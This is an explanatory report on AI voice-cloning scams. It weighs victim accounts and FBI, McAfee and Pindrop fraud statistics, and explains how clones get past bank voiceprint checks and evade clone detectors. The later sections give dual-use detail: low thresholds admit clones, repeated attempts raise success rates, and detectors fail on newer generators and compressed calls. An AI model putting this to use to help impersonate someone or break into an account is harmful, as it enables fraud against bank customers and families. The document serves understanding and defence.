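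The best description of what a clone might sound like comes from the weakest source, TechRadar's *‘It 100% sounded just like her’*. It quotes an X user whose "wife" rang to ask for a credit card number to pay for petrol. His wife was at home with him, and she drives an electric car. He thought that the voice sounded like hers but the cadence was odd, and that the replies came too fast for AI, so he guessed that the caller was using a "voice filter". Voice conversion tends to produce a convincing voice with an odd cadence, because it carries over timbre much better than delivery. He was the only listener in the table who knew during the call that it was fake, so he could listen for faults. But he didn't record it, and TechRadar left open how the caller had made the voice.

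### Why proof is so rare

No public account of these cases reports that an investigator found a cloned voice or that a suspect admitted making one. Police in Huangshi, a city in central China, came closest to confirming one when they caught a member of the gang. Huanqiu's *“耳听为虚” AI拟声骗局已让多名老人上当受骗*, a Chinese report on the trial, describes three grandmothers who each handed over 20,000 yuan on the same day in April 2025. All three insisted they had heard their own grandson. A man named Wu collected the money, and at one home he called the "grandson" again so the grandmother could check the voice.

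The court sentenced Wu to two years and one month in prison. He had taken the job through a friend for at least 1,500 yuan a day, and as a courier he did not need to know how the callers produced the voices. Either the gang had recordings of three schoolboys and their grandmothers' phone numbers, or it used the same sort of tearful young voice on all three women. The grandmothers' certainty fits both explanations, but the second would have required much less preparation.

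Victims seldom record such calls because they don't expect them. The known recording from Scottsdale is of the emergency call, which another mother made, so it can't show whose sobs DeStefano heard. The remaining evidence is the memory of a victim who was terrified at the time and often heard a voice distorted by sobbing.

What victims learn afterwards can also affect how they explain the call. DeStefano found out later that AI scams were common, and Schildhorn concluded that the scammers had used AI because he could think of no other explanation. For someone who is sure of the voice, it is easier to accept that it was cloned than that they mistook a stranger for their own child. But Arshad points out that victims don't always realise that scammers used AI, so some who blame a human impostor may have heard a clone.

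Police have little reason to establish whether a voice was cloned. Philadelphia police told Schildhorn that they would not get involved because he had lost no money, and the FBI told him that the callers used untraceable phones. When police catch someone, prosecutors can pursue the fraud without showing how the callers made the voice, as in Wu's case in Huangshi. Proof of cloning would most likely come from a suspect's phone or computer, or from a cloning service's customer records.

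The Hong Kong case should be easier to test, because the fraudsters sent a voice message instead of calling. Frank on Fraud's *New WhatsApp AI Voice Clone Scam Is Hitting Hard* reports that a man named Wu, a senior manager in his father's company, received the message from his father's hijacked WhatsApp account. It asked him to wire HK$1 million to a business friend, and he did. If he kept the message, experts could compare it with his father's real speech and look for signs of synthesis. The police have warned only that the fraudsters behind a wave of more than 150 such reported cases may be using AI.

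### The $635,000 loss

A much larger figure circulated in June 2026. Saleem's *AI Voice Cloning Scams Are Now Draining As Much As $635,000* (2026) reported that fraudsters in China were cloning the voices of friends and relatives from five seconds of audio, and that some victims had lost as much as 4.3 million yuan, a sum taken from a Chinese technology site. On the same day, 5 June, a Chinese news item, 闪电新闻's *福建有人遭AI仿声10分钟被骗430万* (2026), reported that voice cloners had taken 4.3 million yuan from someone in Fujian province in ten minutes. It credited China Blue News and gave neither the victim's name nor the date of the crime.

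The sum, the province and the ten minutes match a fraud that police in the northern city of Baotou publicised in May 2023. Global Times identified the victim as a Mr Guo, who owned a technology company in Fuzhou, the capital of Fujian. According to China Daily's *Police warn of AI fraud after man duped by 'friend'* (2023), he received a WeChat video call on 20 April from someone who looked and sounded like a friend. The caller said he was bidding for a project in another city and needed to pass the deposit through a company account. Guo recalled that the caller promised to send him the money first.

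Guo sent 4.3 million yuan (then about $612,000). Police and the bank stopped 3.37 million of it, leaving 931,600 yuan (about $133,000) missing. Baotou police attributed the fraud to face-swapping software, according to a Reuters story in The Star, *‘Deepfake’ scam in China fans worries over AI-driven fraud* (2023).

The loss reported in June 2026 therefore almost certainly came from a business fraud committed by video call three years earlier. Newer versions of the story left out the face, replaced the business request with a plea for help, and included money that never reached the fraudsters in the loss. Another news item from 5 June, 都市频道's *AI克隆声音样貌10分钟骗走430万* (2026), still mentions a cloned appearance in its headline, although its text describes only voice cloning over the phone.

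The mistake has since entered a database of AI incidents. The OECD's *AI Voice Cloning and Scam Ads Lead to Financial Harm* (2026), an entry with an AI-written summary, lists the loss among frauds in which scammers imitated relatives. A count of family cases from that database would wrongly include this one, which happened in another year to a businessman deceived by a fake friend. Reports had also exaggerated the original case. A Chinese newspaper article from June 2023, *视频确认了 钱还是被骗了* (2023), described it alongside rumours that AI fraud was breaking out across the country, and called the rumours untrue.

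### What a few seconds of audio changed

Private people have far less public audio than executives do. Brianna DeStefano had a private TikTok account and a public Instagram account, followed mostly by friends and family, with some videos of her ski races. Adobe's VoCo needed 20 minutes of speech, so it could not have cloned her voice. ElevenLabs required a minute or more in January 2023, which would still have excluded many people who appear only in short clips with other people talking. Most of them become possible targets when a few seconds are enough, so the fall from minutes to seconds matters much more for families than for firms.

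Cloning from short clips also makes each attempt quicker and cheaper, which matters because families have less money to steal than firms do. An FBI spokesperson told Karimi that families lose an average of $11,000 in a fake kidnapping, far less than the millions that firms allegedly lost in the Manhattan case. It can be worth a gang's time to spend days on one chief executive, but not on a family that may pay $5,400. Cloning a voice from a short clip takes minutes, and by 2023 it cost as little as $5 a month, according to Farid.

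The fraudster still has to connect the clip to a relative's phone number, and a video of a girl skiing doesn't show who her mother is. Fraudsters who can clone a voice from one short message could get both the recording and the victim's contact details from a hijacked WhatsApp account. The account may hold voice messages that the owner has sent, which are often only seconds long, and it shows which contacts trust the owner. If the Hong Kong police are right about AI, the gang there may have worked this way.

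Some victims and reporters suspect that fraudsters call people just to record their voices. DeStefano now rarely speaks first when she answers a call, and the Chinese news item of June 2026 advised people to say as little as possible to strangers. Experts consulted for the Taiwan FactCheck Center's *網傳「接到陌生電話不要先講話,不出聲要直接掛掉,AI會蒐集民眾聲音」* (2024) thought this fear was exaggerated. They said five to ten seconds of continuous speech could be enough for a clone, but phone sound is poor and a few words of greeting would hardly produce a good copy. Newer software handles poor recordings better, but a video or voice message would still give a fraudster much more speech to copy than a "hello".

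## What fraud statistics show and miss

These cases became public because a victim, a reporter or a prosecutor described them, so they can't show how common cloned-voice fraud is. Official totals cover far more victims. The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report*, from the bureau's internet crime complaint centre, was the first to count complaints that mention AI. It recorded 22,364, with losses of $893 million. The complaints made up 2.2% of the roughly one million that IC3 received in 2025, and the losses made up 4.3% of the $20.9 billion reported.

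IC3 labels a complaint as AI-related if the information in it "contains a reference to artificial intelligence". The label therefore covers chatbots, faked photographs and invented dating profiles as well as voices, and the FBI's tables have no separate line for cloned voices. The type of crime is the best available guide to which complaints involve them.

| Crime type | Complaints mentioning AI | Share of all complaints of that type | Losses in those complaints | Share of all losses of that type |
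|---|---|---|---|---|
| Investment fraud | 4,356 | 6.0% | $632.0 million | 7.3% |
| Business email compromise | 135 | 0.5% | $30.3 million | 1.0% |
| Confidence and romance scams | 626 | 2.7% | $19.0 million | 2.0% |
| Employment fraud | 691 | 2.8% | $12.6 million | 3.5% |
| Government impersonation | 260 | 0.8% | $7.1 million | 0.9% |
| Extortion | 1,764 | 2.0% | $2.9 million | 2.4% |

Investment fraud accounts for 71% of the AI-related losses. According to the FBI, investment scammers use AI to hold thousands of written conversations at once and to make videos in which celebrities or executives appear to recommend an investment. Some of those videos contain cloned voices, but celebrities have hours of speech online to copy, so cloning their voices doesn't require tools that work from short recordings.

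Boss fraud mostly falls under business email compromise (BEC), the FBI's category for impersonation scams that trick firms into making payments. Family emergency scams belong to the confidence category, and a fake kidnapping could count as extortion. Losses from AI-related complaints in these three categories came to $52 million, about 6% of losses from all AI-related complaints. Cloned voices must account for only part of that $52 million, because many of the complaints concern fake e-mails, dating profiles or images.

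The totals are also rough. The crime types in the FBI's AI table add up to 13,496 complaints and $799 million, which leaves almost 8,900 complaints and $95 million without a type. Some of those could be cloning cases. The FBI also gives two numbers for complaints that involve both AI and cryptocurrency, 7,623 in one table and 8,712 in another.

### Boss fraud since 2023

If the lack of a convincing voice had been limiting boss fraud, losses from business email compromise (BEC) should have risen as cheap voice cloning spread between 2023 and 2025.

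| Year | BEC complaints | BEC losses | Average loss per complaint |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 21,489 | $2.95 billion | $137,000 |
| 2024 | 21,442 | $2.77 billion | $129,000 |
| 2025 | 24,768 | $3.05 billion | $123,000 |

Losses from business email compromise (BEC) rose by about 3% over the two years, while all losses reported to the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3) rose by about two-thirds. BEC complaints increased by 16% in 2025, but all IC3 complaints increased by 17%, so firms may just have been reporting more. The average loss per BEC complaint fell each year. Voice cloning has evidently not caused a surge large enough to change the overall total.

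The totals could easily hide a smaller effect from voice cloning. Losses to business e-mail compromise (BEC) fell by $177 million in one year and rose by $276 million in the next, while losses in reports that mentioned AI were only $30 million. Cloned-voice fraud could have grown several times over without standing out. Better checks on payment requests may also have reduced e-mail fraud while phone fraud increased. If a gang that used to send fake e-mails adds a cloned voice and steals the same amount, the total stays the same.

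Many cases in the category involve no voice. The FBI describes a 2025 case in which an older buyer in Missouri received an e-mail that seemed to come from the title company handling a property purchase, with instructions to wire more than $1.3 million to a fraudulent account. Thousands of cases like this make it hard to see what happened to the minority that relied on a phone call.

The 135 complaints that mention AI had an average loss of about $224,000, nearly twice the average for BEC. This could mean that cloned voices help fraudsters get larger payments, but a company that loses more has more reason to investigate how the fraud worked. With so few complaints, one or two very large losses could also account for the difference.

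Other impersonation frauds grew much faster. Losses to callers and writers posing as government officials doubled between 2023 and 2025, from $394 million to $798 million, while losses to fake technical support rose from $925 million to $2.1 billion. Victims have usually never heard the voice of the person the caller claims to be, so the caller has no particular voice to clone. Software might still help the caller hide an accent, and the victim would be unlikely to know. But the growth shows that phone fraud can expand quickly without copying a familiar voice.

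### Family emergency scams

The FBI's figures for family emergency scams are much smaller. The *2023 Elder Fraud Report* lists over 200 complaints to IC3 that year about grandparent scams from people over 60, who lost about $2.3 million. The *2024 IC3 Annual Report* lists 357 complaints and $2.7 million in losses for "emergency scams". For 2025 the FBI reported losses of just over $5 million to what it called distress scams.

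The apparent doubling in 2025 is the best evidence in these statistics that cheap cloning may have helped fraudsters, but it is weak evidence because the FBI changed the label each year and the 2023 figure leaves out younger victims. Overall losses to confidence and romance scams also rose 38% in 2025.

Complaints had not risen by 2024. The 650 reports from January 2020 to June 2021, before cheap cloning websites were available, averaged 36 a month, and the 357 complaints in 2024 averaged 30.

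The $5 million is only an upper limit on reported losses to voice cloning. The FBI describes cloning in the same paragraph as the figure but does not say how many of the victims heard a cloned voice. iTnews' *AI-assisted fraud makes big debut in FBI's cybercrime stats* nevertheless attributes the whole sum to scams that used cloned voices.

Many victims of these scams never appear in the FBI's figures. *New FBI Report*, from AARP, the American organisation for older people, points out that people often don't report fraud, and that the FBI collects reports of internet crime while the FTC covers consumer scams more broadly. A grandparent who gets a scam call may think of the local police first, as DeStefano did. The FTC received about 3 million complaints in 2025, with $15.9 billion in losses, and some victims will have reported to both agencies.

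### Errors in both directions

The FBI believes its AI figures are too low. Investment scam losses exceeded $8 billion, but complaints that mention AI accounted for only $632 million, and the FBI concludes that many victims do not realise how far AI may be involved. The same gap would appear if most investment scams did not use AI, so the comparison cannot show whether victims failed to notice it.

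The evidence that victims fail to recognise AI is stronger. In Barrington and colleagues' experiment, listeners who had no warning usually accepted a clone as the real person. Many victims don't notice the fraud while it is happening. An FBI programme contacted 3,780 victims of cryptocurrency investment fraud in 2025, and 78% of them did not know they were being defrauded. The Manhattan indictment alleges losses of $129 million, more than four times the FBI's 2025 figure for business email compromise involving AI, although the alleged scheme was worldwide and ran for 20 months. Some of its victims may have reported a fraudulent call to the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center without suspecting that software was involved.

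The count can also be too high, because a complaint only needs to mention AI to be included. It would include someone who lost money to a fake company selling "AI trading" software, even if the fraudsters used no AI. It would also include a father who concluded, as Schildhorn did, that only a computer could have produced his son's voice.

The label depends on what people write, so publicity can push the number up. If more victims hear about voice cloning in 2026, more will probably mention it, even if fraudsters behave as they did in 2025. The FBI has no AI totals for earlier years to compare with.

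The error probably runs in a different direction for each kind of fraud. An employee who followed a chief executive's instructions may learn only that the request was false and has no particular reason to blame software, so the BEC figure is probably too low. Parents who were sure they heard their child's voice are more likely to blame software, so the AI count for reported family scams may be too high. Neither error is large enough to measure from the complaints alone.

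### McAfee's one in four

Surveys can reach victims who never file a complaint. The most quoted one appears in *Beware the Artificial Impostor* (2023), published by McAfee, which sells security software. In April 2023, a market research firm invited people by e-mail to fill in an online questionnaire, and 7,054 adults in seven countries completed it. Ten percent said they had experienced an AI voice scam, and another 15% said someone they knew had.

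McAfee announced in a press release that a quarter of adults had "experienced some kind of AI voice scam". That figure combined people who had experienced one themselves with people who had only heard about one from someone else, and the second group was larger. One scam call can also be counted many times, since the person who received it may tell a dozen friends.

Even the 10% is hard to believe. In the United States the figure was 14%, which would mean about 36 million adults. The survey took place less than three months after ElevenLabs released its test version. Respondents had no way to check whether a caller had used software, and 70% said they could not tell a cloned voice from a real one or were unsure whether they could. Many probably counted ordinary scam calls they had since come to suspect were cloned, or an impostor's text messages.

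McAfee also reported that 77% of victims had lost money, but did not explain whom it counted as a victim. If it meant everyone who had received such a call, about three in four calls succeeded, far more than the public cases suggest. The company illustrated its findings with five accounts copied from comments on an FTC web page. None of the five describes making a payment, and several explain how they recognized the call as a scam.

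The report is also a source for the claim that three or four seconds of speech gives an "85% match". McAfee's researchers got that number by using their own judgment to rate the likeness of clones on a scale, so it is not comparable with the speaker similarity scores in research papers. The report also recommends identity monitoring, which McAfee sells.

Some of the losses McAfee cites to show the scale of the problem involved no voice. British victims lost £1.5 million in four months to WhatsApp messages from a supposed relative, and Australian victims of similar texts lost an average of $5,742 each in 2022, close to what Del Mastro and her husband lost.

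### One call in 750

Bank call centres are the other common source of numbers. In *The voice fraud threat to banking*, Goldstein and Sattar (2026) write that synthetic-voice attacks on financial institutions increased about 20-fold in 2024 and that about one in 750 banking calls was flagged as potentially fraudulent. They give no source for either number. Goldstein runs a company that uses AI to detect fraud, and Sattar advises it.

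The second number probably comes from Pindrop, which sells fraud detection to call centres. Biometric Update's *Pindrop claims up to 99% accuracy detecting synthetic voice fraud* gives Pindrop's rate for the end of 2023 as one in 756 calls. This rate covers all fraudulent calls, including those in which a person recites stolen personal details in their own voice. Readers could easily mistake it for the rate of cloned voices when it appears beside a sentence about synthetic voices.

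Pindrop has published such rates for over a decade. The Atlanta Fed's *Call Center Phone Fraud* (2014) cites an early one, and Biometric Update's *Voice fraud spike driven by breaches and increasing use* and *Trust in the age of agentic AI* cite later ones.

| Date | Fraudulent calls, according to Pindrop | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| 2014 | 1 in 2,500 | Atlanta Fed |
| 2017 | 1 in 638 | Biometric Update |
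| 2021 | 1 in 1,200 | Biometric Update |
| End of 2023 | 1 in 756 | Biometric Update |
| 2025 | 1 in 599 | Biometric Update |

The fraud rate rose most steeply before 2017, and Jemine's free cloning software did not appear until 2019. Pindrop's recent publicity starts the series in 2021, so it shows fraud doubling just as cloning became cheap. Over the whole series, the recent increase looks more like a return to an earlier level, since the 2025 rate is only about 7% higher than the 2017 rate.

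Pindrop's fraud rate also depends on which companies' calls it analyses. Its clients have included eight of the ten largest US banks, according to Biometric Update's *Pindrop report finds 90 voice fraud attacks occur every minute*. Speech Technology's *Voice Deepfake Fraud Surged 1300 Percent* reports that one in 127 calls to retail call centres was fraudulent in 2024, five times the rate at financial institutions. Signing up more retailers would therefore raise Pindrop's overall rate even if the rate at banks stayed the same. Better detection would also raise it, even if fraudsters made no more calls, because Pindrop counts only the fraud identified in its clients' call centres. The rate also doesn't measure thefts, since the Atlanta Fed notes that a fraudulent call may not lead directly to a loss.

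Pindrop's 2024 growth figures for synthetic voices disagree with one another. Speech Technology reports a 1,300% rise in deepfake fraud attempts, from one a month to seven a day, but that change would be a rise of more than 20,000%. A summary on Pindrop's website gives a 680% rise in "deepfake activity". For banks, synthetic voice attacks rose 149%, to about two and a half times as many, far below the 20-fold rise in Goldstein and Sattar's article.

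Pindrop may have measured something different each time. Synthetic speech on a call also doesn't prove fraud. Pindrop's *Voice Intelligence and Security Report* (2025) acknowledges in a heading that not all synthetic voices are malicious. A customer who has lost the ability to speak might use one to call the bank. Without the starting number of attacks, a bank manager can't tell whether a 149% rise means a few more calls a year or thousands more.

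## How voiceprint systems work and how clones pass them

Some banks and government agencies verify callers by having them speak a short phrase, which software compares with a stored voiceprint. Researchers judge voice clones in almost the same way, so improvements in cloning software tend to make the check weaker.

### From speech to a score

Services Australia's *Create your voiceprint* describes how customers enrol a voiceprint with Centrelink, Australia's welfare payments service. They phone from somewhere quiet, enter a customer number and say "In Australia, my voice identifies me" three times. A staff member then confirms the enrolment, using identity documents if the customer has no temporary PIN.

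Voiceprint software generally works as follows:

1. It computes a speaker embedding from the enrolment phrases and stores it as the voiceprint.
2. When someone phones later and speaks, it computes a new embedding. Some systems use the same phrase every time. Others ask for a different one, as in the description in University of Waterloo's *How secure are voice authentication systems really?*
3. It calculates the cosine similarity between the new embedding and the voiceprint.
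4. It accepts the caller if the score reaches a threshold that the bank or its supplier has chosen, and rejects the caller otherwise.

If v is the voiceprint and c is the embedding from the call, the score is

similarity = (v · c) / (|v| |c|)

The top line multiplies the two lists number by number and adds the results. The bottom line divides by the lengths of the two lists, so only their direction matters.

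Suppose, with invented numbers, that an embedding had only three entries and a customer's voiceprint was (3, 4, 0). On a later call, the customer's speech gives (4, 3, 0). Multiplying the matching entries and adding the products gives 24. Each vector has length 5, so the score is 24/(5 × 5), or 0.96. A stranger whose speech gives (4, 0, 3) scores 12/25, or 0.48. With a threshold of 0.70, the software would accept the customer and reject the stranger. Real embeddings have hundreds of entries, and genuine customers score well below 0.96.

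### Choosing the threshold

Lloyds Bank's website promised that its Voice ID would recognise customers even with a cold or a sore throat, according to Vice's *How I Broke Into a Bank Account With an AI-Generated Voice*. To do this, a bank needs a match-score threshold low enough to accept a hoarse customer on a bad line.

A false acceptance happens when the software accepts someone who is not the customer, and a false rejection happens when it turns the real customer away. Lowering the threshold reduces false rejections but increases false acceptances. Researchers often summarise a system by its equal error rate, the error rate at the threshold where both mistakes are equally common. A perfect system scores 0%, and guessing scores 50%.

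A bank can choose a different threshold. In *Vulnerabilities of Audio-Based Biometric Authentication Systems Against Deepfake Speech Synthesis*, Hong, Jiang and colleagues (2026) set the threshold so that the software would wrongly accept one impostor in 10,000, which they describe as standard where regulation is strict. But the impostors used to calculate such rates are usually other people speaking in their own voices.

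In another example with invented numbers, a bank tests its software on 1,000 calls from customers, 1,000 from strangers using their own voices and 1,000 from clones of the customers' voices. Customers score 0.72 on average, strangers 0.10 and clones 0.62. Each group's scores follow a bell curve, with a standard deviation of 0.08 for customers and clones and 0.12 for strangers. The table gives rounded results.

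| Threshold | Customers rejected | Strangers accepted | Clones accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 400 | 0 | 160 |
| 0.67 | 270 | 0 | 270 |
| 0.60 | 70 | 0 | 600 |
| 0.47 | 1 | 1 | 970 |

At a threshold of 0.70, the software rejects 400 customers, more than any bank would accept. Lowering the threshold to 0.60 admits 330 of them but also lets in 440 more clones. A bank that tested only with strangers would see no harm in the change, because the software rejects every stranger at both thresholds.

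The same software has an equal error rate of 0.1% against strangers and 27% against clones. A supplier could truthfully advertise the 0.1% figure, and a bank that chose its threshold from that figure would accept nearly every clone.

### Why clones score so well

Since at least 2018, cloning software has used encoders trained for speaker verification. Developers later began using the verification score to train the generator itself.

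*F5R-TTS* (2025) describes speaker similarity and correct words as the two most critical aspects of voice cloning. After ordinary training, the model makes several attempts at the same sentence. One network checks the words in each attempt, and another calculates the attempt's cosine similarity to the real speaker. The attempt's reward is a weighted sum of the two results. Further training then makes speech like the above-average attempts more likely and speech like the below-average ones less likely.

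Developers now commonly improve clones by rewarding the model for similarity to the target speaker. *TTS-1 Technical Report* (2025) and *AuK Technical Report* (2026) both include a similarity reward calculated by a speaker verification model. *Beyond Fixed Targets* (2026) adapts a model to a new speaker from a single recording, using cosine similarity as the only reward. The developers want clones to sound like the right person and are not trying to fool banks, but this training raises the number that a bank's software calculates.

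A bank's supplier can keep its network secret, which offers some protection. But training a voice cloning system to score higher on one network seems to raise its scores on others too. In *FlowTTS-GRPO* (2026), training on one network's similarity score also raised the score from a second network not used in the training. This is weaker evidence than a test on a bank's software, which may differ more from the training network than the second network did.

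A fraudster also doesn't have the recording used to create the voiceprint. Clones tend to match the clip they were made from more closely than other recordings of the same speaker, so a clone made from a social media video probably scores lower against a bank's voiceprint than published results suggest. But a customer's own calls also differ from the enrolment recording, which lowers their scores too. Clark and colleagues' clones usually scored higher than a second real recording of the speaker, so a threshold strict enough to stop such clones would also lock out many customers.

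### Tests against real systems

Journalists have tested clones of their own voices on their own accounts. Joseph Cox described his attempt on Lloyds Bank in the Vice article. A Guardian Australia reporter then tried the Centrelink system, a test covered in Biometric Update's *AI tools make layering technologies a requirement for voice authentication* and the AI Incident Database's *Incident 523*. Shari Vahl of the BBC described her tests of two British banks in *Cloned customer voice beats bank security checks*.

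| Date | Tester | System | Speech used for the clone | Other proof | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | Joseph Cox | Lloyds Bank | About five minutes, recorded for the test | Date of birth | Accepted after several failures |
| March 2023 | Guardian Australia reporter | Centrelink | Four minutes | Customer reference number | Accepted |
| 2024 | Shari Vahl | Santander and Halifax | A radio interview | Call from her registered phone number | Accepted by both |

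None of these clones came from a few seconds of speech. Cox read aloud for about five minutes, which gave him far better recordings than most fraudsters could find of a private person. Vahl's test is closer to a real attack because her clone came from a broadcast, but few bank customers have broadcast recordings of their voices.

A voice alone would not have been enough in any of the three tests. The testers had the other proof of identity they needed because they were impersonating themselves. Cox pointed out that dates of birth are easy to get from data breaches. Vahl thought a criminal would need her unlocked phone, which a thief could snatch from her hand.

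A caller who gets past the voice check could do some damage even without moving money. Cox reached his balance and a list of recent transactions. Vahl's programme had recently heard from a woman who trusted a caller posing as her bank because he knew what she had been spending. A fraudster could use a clone to get such details from the bank's computer, then phone the customer in their own voice, which the customer wouldn't need to recognise.

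Lloyds told Vice that it had seen no fraud against its customers involving a synthetic voice, and that Voice ID had significantly reduced phone-banking fraud. Santander told Vahl that it had seen no fraud resulting from voice ID. Both banks, like Halifax, argued that the system was safer than asking customers for things they know. The comparison is fair, since fraudsters can buy security answers or trick people into revealing them. The reports of no fraud are less reassuring, because software that accepts a clone records a normal login, and a bank would have to investigate a customer's complaint to find out what had happened.

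Successful tests are also more likely to be publicised, because failures make weaker news stories. AlterNet's *'A tactic scammers are increasingly adopting'* does report one near miss, in which Amanda Hoover of Business Insider tried an AI voice and some basic personal information on her own bank, and it "almost worked".

In 2023, Andre Kassis and Urs Hengartner of the University of Waterloo published attacks on voice authentication systems, including attacks designed to get past checks for synthetic speech. On the weaker systems, the attacks succeeded up to 99% of the time within six attempts. Against Amazon Connect, a call-centre service, a single four-second attack succeeded 10% of the time, and the rate passed 40% in under thirty seconds. Repetition alone could explain that rise, because five independent attempts with a 10% chance each would succeed at least once in about 41% of cases.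 If so, a bank's security depends heavily on how many attempts it allows.

Laboratory tests since then have used newer cloning software. Hong and colleagues at Hong Kong Polytechnic University and the Chinese online bank WeBank trained three free cloning systems on 20 minutes of speech from each of 50 Mandarin speakers, then tested the clones on a speaker verification model.

| Cloning system | Average similarity to the real speaker | Clones accepted |
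|---|---|---|
| Bert-VITS2 (text-to-speech) | 0.679 | 82.7% |
| GPT-SoVITS (text-to-speech) | 0.598 | 56.2% |
| RVC (voice conversion) | 0.558 | 43.1% |

Two real recordings of one person typically score between 0.6 and 0.8, according to Hong and colleagues. The acceptance rates in the table suggest a threshold of about 0.58, just below that range. Raising it to 0.68 would still let through about half of the Bert-VITS2 clones and would reject many genuine speakers. The paper's summary refers to commercial verification systems, but Hong and colleagues describe a research model they trained themselves, so the percentages may not apply to any particular bank.

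Twenty minutes of speech is also a lot by current voice-cloning standards. *When Fine-Tuning is Not Enough* (2025) compared clones of each volunteer made from one sentence, 16 sentences and all of the volunteer's recordings. Every clone scored above 0.70 on a speaker verification model, including those made from one sentence. The cloning software was based on Tacotron 2, a 2017 design, and generated each voice from a speaker embedding, which is also the only thing this kind of check scores.

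In tests, many voice clones fail, and the better voiceprint systems reject most single attempts. But a fraudster can often try again, and a check that accepts even one clone in ten is poor protection for a large transfer. In July 2025 Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said that some financial institutions still accepted a voiceprint as authority to move a lot of money and that AI had "fully defeated" the method (Fortune, 2025), a slightly stronger claim than the tests support.

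### Clone detectors

A bank can add a clone detector, which looks for traces that speech software leaves in the sound, regardless of who is speaking. These include breaks in the regular pattern of the sound wave, distorted resonances and unnatural detail at high frequencies. Most recent detectors are neural networks that learn what to look for from examples of real and synthetic speech, so it is hard to tell which traces they rely on.

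Sukhdeve, Storey and Imtiaz (2026), in *Which Acoustic Features Survive Compression?*, looked for clues that a human investigator could explain. They compared 36 measurements of real and synthetic speech and found large differences in only four, all involving the first formant, the lowest resonance of the vocal tract, which changes as the speaker's mouth opens and closes. It averaged 666 hertz in real speech and 553 hertz in synthetic speech, and it varied more in real speech. However, speech from one of the six generators averaged 660 hertz, almost the same as real speech.

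Researchers compare detectors mainly through ASVspoof, a series of public challenges. The organisers publish real and synthetic speech for training, then score the entrants' detectors on clips from other generators. The 2021 test on phone-quality speech had about 181,000 clips from 13 generators that were not in the training data. The organisers sent the clips through seven kinds of phone line or compression.

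Wang, Delgado and colleagues (2024), in *ASVspoof 5*, made the task harder by recording many more speakers in varied surroundings and asking outsiders to contribute attacks. Some attacks included changes meant to mislead a detector. The attacks badly weakened the organisers' baseline systems, though the entrants' systems did much better. One part of the challenge scores the detector together with the voiceprint check, which is closer to what a bank needs. According to *Joint Optimization of Speaker and Spoof Detectors for Spoofing-Robust Automatic Speaker Verification* (2025), the final test for that part contained 16 kinds of attack, while the training data came from eight text-to-speech systems.

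### New clones defeat old detectors

The best detectors have equal error rates below 1% on the 2019 ASVspoof data, but they do much worse on speech from outside the laboratory. *Does Audio Deepfake Detection Generalize?* (2022) reported that error rates rose by about 200 to 1,000 percent on real-world fakes, and the detectors often did no better than guessing. Training the best detector on the rest of the 2019 data as well did not help.

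Chandra, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Deepfake-Eval-2024*, collected 56.5 hours of audio that people had flagged as possibly fake during 2024, mostly on social media. They tested three freely available detectors on it and measured AUC, the chance that a detector rates a random fake as more suspicious than a random real clip. Guessing scores 0.5. The detectors had scored 0.99 or 1.00 on their original test data, but they scored 0.43, 0.53 and 0.58 on the new collection, and one of them labelled everything as fake.

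Training the same detectors on part of the new collection raised their accuracy to between 82% and 86%. The best commercial detector reached 89% and missed 16% of the fakes. These figures probably overstate how well the commercial detector works. When Chandra and colleagues could not trace a clip's source, they labelled it fake only if it had audible signs of being fake and at least two commercial detectors agreed, so clones that fooled those detectors were more likely to be left out of the test.

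Older detectors do even worse on speech from newer cloning software. Hong and colleagues' detector had an equal error rate of 0.83% on speech from the three cloning systems it was trained on, but 24.84% on a small set of clips that included speech from eight newer systems. In *VoxENES 2026*, Sharma and Wang (2026) tested eight detectors on ten recent systems, including Qwen3-TTS and VibeVoice. The best detector had an equal error rate of 28.98%, and five of the eight were close to guessing or worse. All eight did especially badly on Seed-VC, a voice conversion system, with equal error rates of at least 41%.

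Detectors fail in this way because they learn the traces that particular generators leave in speech. A new design leaves different or fewer traces, and the detector has no examples of them to learn from. Hong and colleagues say that new designs appear monthly, while retraining a detector can take months or years. *Audio Deepfake Detection in the Age of Advanced Text-to-Speech models* (2026) also notes that none of the test collections it reviewed contained speech from the newest systems, and that most research used neutral, read speech. Most detectors also work on finished recordings, while a bank needs an answer during the call.

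These studies may exaggerate the danger to a bank whose supplier retrains its detector often. Sharma and Wang deliberately used detectors as published, some of them trained on speech from 2019. But a supplier can only train its detector on cloning software it knows about, and a fraudster can use other software.

### What a phone call removes

A phone line's narrow frequency range hides many of the traces a detector needs, and compression throws away fine detail that people hardly notice. Sukhdeve and colleagues trained a detector on clean recordings, using all 36 of their measurements. Its equal error rate was 9.5% on similar recordings and 23.5% on the 2021 ASVspoof test. Part of that rise came from unfamiliar voice generators, but the rate also varied by 13.1 percentage points across the seven kinds of line and compression.

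The error rate of a detector that used only the four formant measurements varied by just 3.4 points. It was higher than the larger detector's on clean speech, at 17.0%, and about the same on the 2021 test, at 22.9%. Sukhdeve and colleagues propose the smaller detector as a way to explain a detector's result to an investigator, but an error rate that high would make it a poor check by itself.

Heavy compression can raise a detector's error rate as much as a new generator can. In *Exposing and Mitigating Neural Codec Vulnerabilities in Audio Deepfake Detection* (2026), a detector's error rate rose from 8.28% on ordinary recordings to 25.13% at the heaviest setting of three common compression formats. At a lighter setting, it was about 8%.

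Compression by neural networks causes a further problem because some cloning systems, such as VALL-E, use the same technique to produce speech. A detector that learns to treat traces of this compression as signs of a fake may flag a real person whose call has passed through similar software. The researchers tried to prepare the detector by training it on several neural codecs at once, but its average error on speech from those codecs hardly changed, and its error on ordinary recordings more than doubled, to 18.04%. Training on a single codec worked better, but most of the error remained.

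Noise is easier to deal with. Hong and colleagues' detector had an error rate of 0.83% on clean speech and 16.24% on noisy speech. Training on artificially degraded recordings reduced the error rate on noisy speech to 2.55%. Sharma and Wang found that white noise made fakes easier for their best detector to spot, but they added noise only to the fakes, so the detector may have been picking up the noise.

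### Few clones among many calls

Even an accurate detector raises mostly false alarms if clones are rare. Suppose that a bank receives 750,000 calls, that one in 750 is fraudulent, the rate Goldstein and Sattar gave in the ABA Banking Journal, and that all 1,000 fraudulent calls use clones, which is certainly too high. A detector that catches 99% of clones and wrongly flags 1% of genuine callers would catch 990 clones and flag 7,490 customers, so only about 12% of its alarms would be correct.

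If p is the share of calls that use a clone, r the share of clones that the detector catches and f the share of genuine calls that it wrongly flags, then

share of alarms that are right = rp / (rp + f(1 − p))

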